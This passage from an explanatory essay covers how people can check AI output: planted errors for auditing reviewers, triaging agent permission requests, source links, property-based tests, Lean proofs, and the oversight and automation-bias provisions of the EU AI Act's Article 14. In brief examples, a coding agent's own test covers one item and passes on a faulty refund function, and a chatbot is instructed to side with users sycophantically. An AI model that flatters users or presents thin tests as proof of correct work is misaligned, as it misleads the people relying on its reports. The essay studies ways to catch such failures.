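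Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by interrupting the runs of clean work that lead them to stop checking. The firm can then tell reviewers whether they caught each error. In Shaw and Nave's study, this kind of feedback, together with payment, helped people solving puzzles reject more wrong answers. None of the studies described here tested planted errors as a remedy, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

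Someone has to write the planted errors, keep a list of them, and remove any that the reviewer misses before a customer sees them. If the reviewer sees too many, she may come to think the system is worse than it is and reject correct work, so the firm should also count how often she rejects outputs known to be correct.

Apart from audits, the checking rule implies that a reviewer should give priority to outputs where an error would do the most harm, whichever model wrote them. Sorting by stakes can also reduce approval fatigue. Suppose only three of an agent's sixty permission requests could lead to something irreversible, such as deleting data. If the software asks about those three and lets the others run on a copy of the files, the developer can spend a minute on each request and finish in three minutes instead of an hour. Safety then depends on the rule that sorts the requests, so someone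 has to test that rule too.

### Making the check cheap

Making checks cheaper makes more of them worthwhile for a busy reviewer. In the earlier example, a $20 check was worth doing only if more than 5% of outputs were wrong. If the cost falls to $4, the threshold falls to 1%, so even the known model, with its 2% error rate, is worth checking.

Experiments suggest that whether people check depends heavily on how much effort it takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. The partial explanations were meant to make people think for themselves. They reduced overreliance, but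 less than full explanations did, perhaps because full ones were easier to check.

Links to sources make a text easier to check. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, the links led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which few other remedies did. But most people never opened a link, and those who did spent about twice as long on a question.

A link would help the lawyer more if it opened the judgment at the passage cited for the claim. She would discover the invented decision in seconds because there would be nothing to open. If a real decision were cited for something the court never held, she would still have to read a page, but not the whole judgment.

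The easiest way to check code is often a test that runs automatically on every later change. The agent's own test for the refund function covered one item and passed. A developer could instead write a rule that applies to any order: if a customer returns everything, the refund should equal what she paid. A program can try this rule on thousands of invented orders and would soon find one that breaks it, with several items and a discount. The rule takes a few minutes to write and almost no effort to run again. But a badly chosen rule can block correct changes, as some of the stricter tests did for the Django patches.

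Proof checkers go furthest in replacing reputation with checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical proof so that a small program checks every step against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the text around it sounds. But Lean rejects even a sound argument if it has a gap, so someone has to fill in every detail, though AI has made that much faster.

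In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. In the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement they meant. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, and its consequences for quantum computers follow by a further argument. A reader has to check that the formal definitions match the ones mathematicians use, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is far less work than checking the whole proof, but missing a mistake in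 the definitions or assumptions can make a valid proof useless. If a developer asked for a proof that the refund function never pays back more than the customer paid, a function that never refunded anything would pass.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

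The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The lawyer's summary tool and most coding agents would probably fall outside Article 14.

The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch. A provider might try to satisfy the part about automation bias with an on-screen warning or a paragraph in the manual, but the evidence that this would change what people do is weak. Skitka's reminders to verify, for example, made no difference.

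Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But they were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw no warning, and no more willing to make amends. A warning might work better for legal citations because, unlike advice about a personal conflict, they can be checked against a source.

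Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings could reduce the influence of an AI's mistakes. In the first experiment, people read how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, and stressing the risk of error helped more than stressing the AI's accuracy. A specific error rate may be more useful than a general caution because it gives people some idea of how much to check.

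Even a fully aware overseer may have no time to check and no idea which of forty outputs is wrong. Article 14 requires an actual check in one case, when a system identifies a person from biometric data such as a face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Two people who each miss 20% of false matches would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. But some pairs of faces fool most people, and each reviewer may relax because the other will also look. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, so an employer should plant some false matches to find out how many get past both reviewers.
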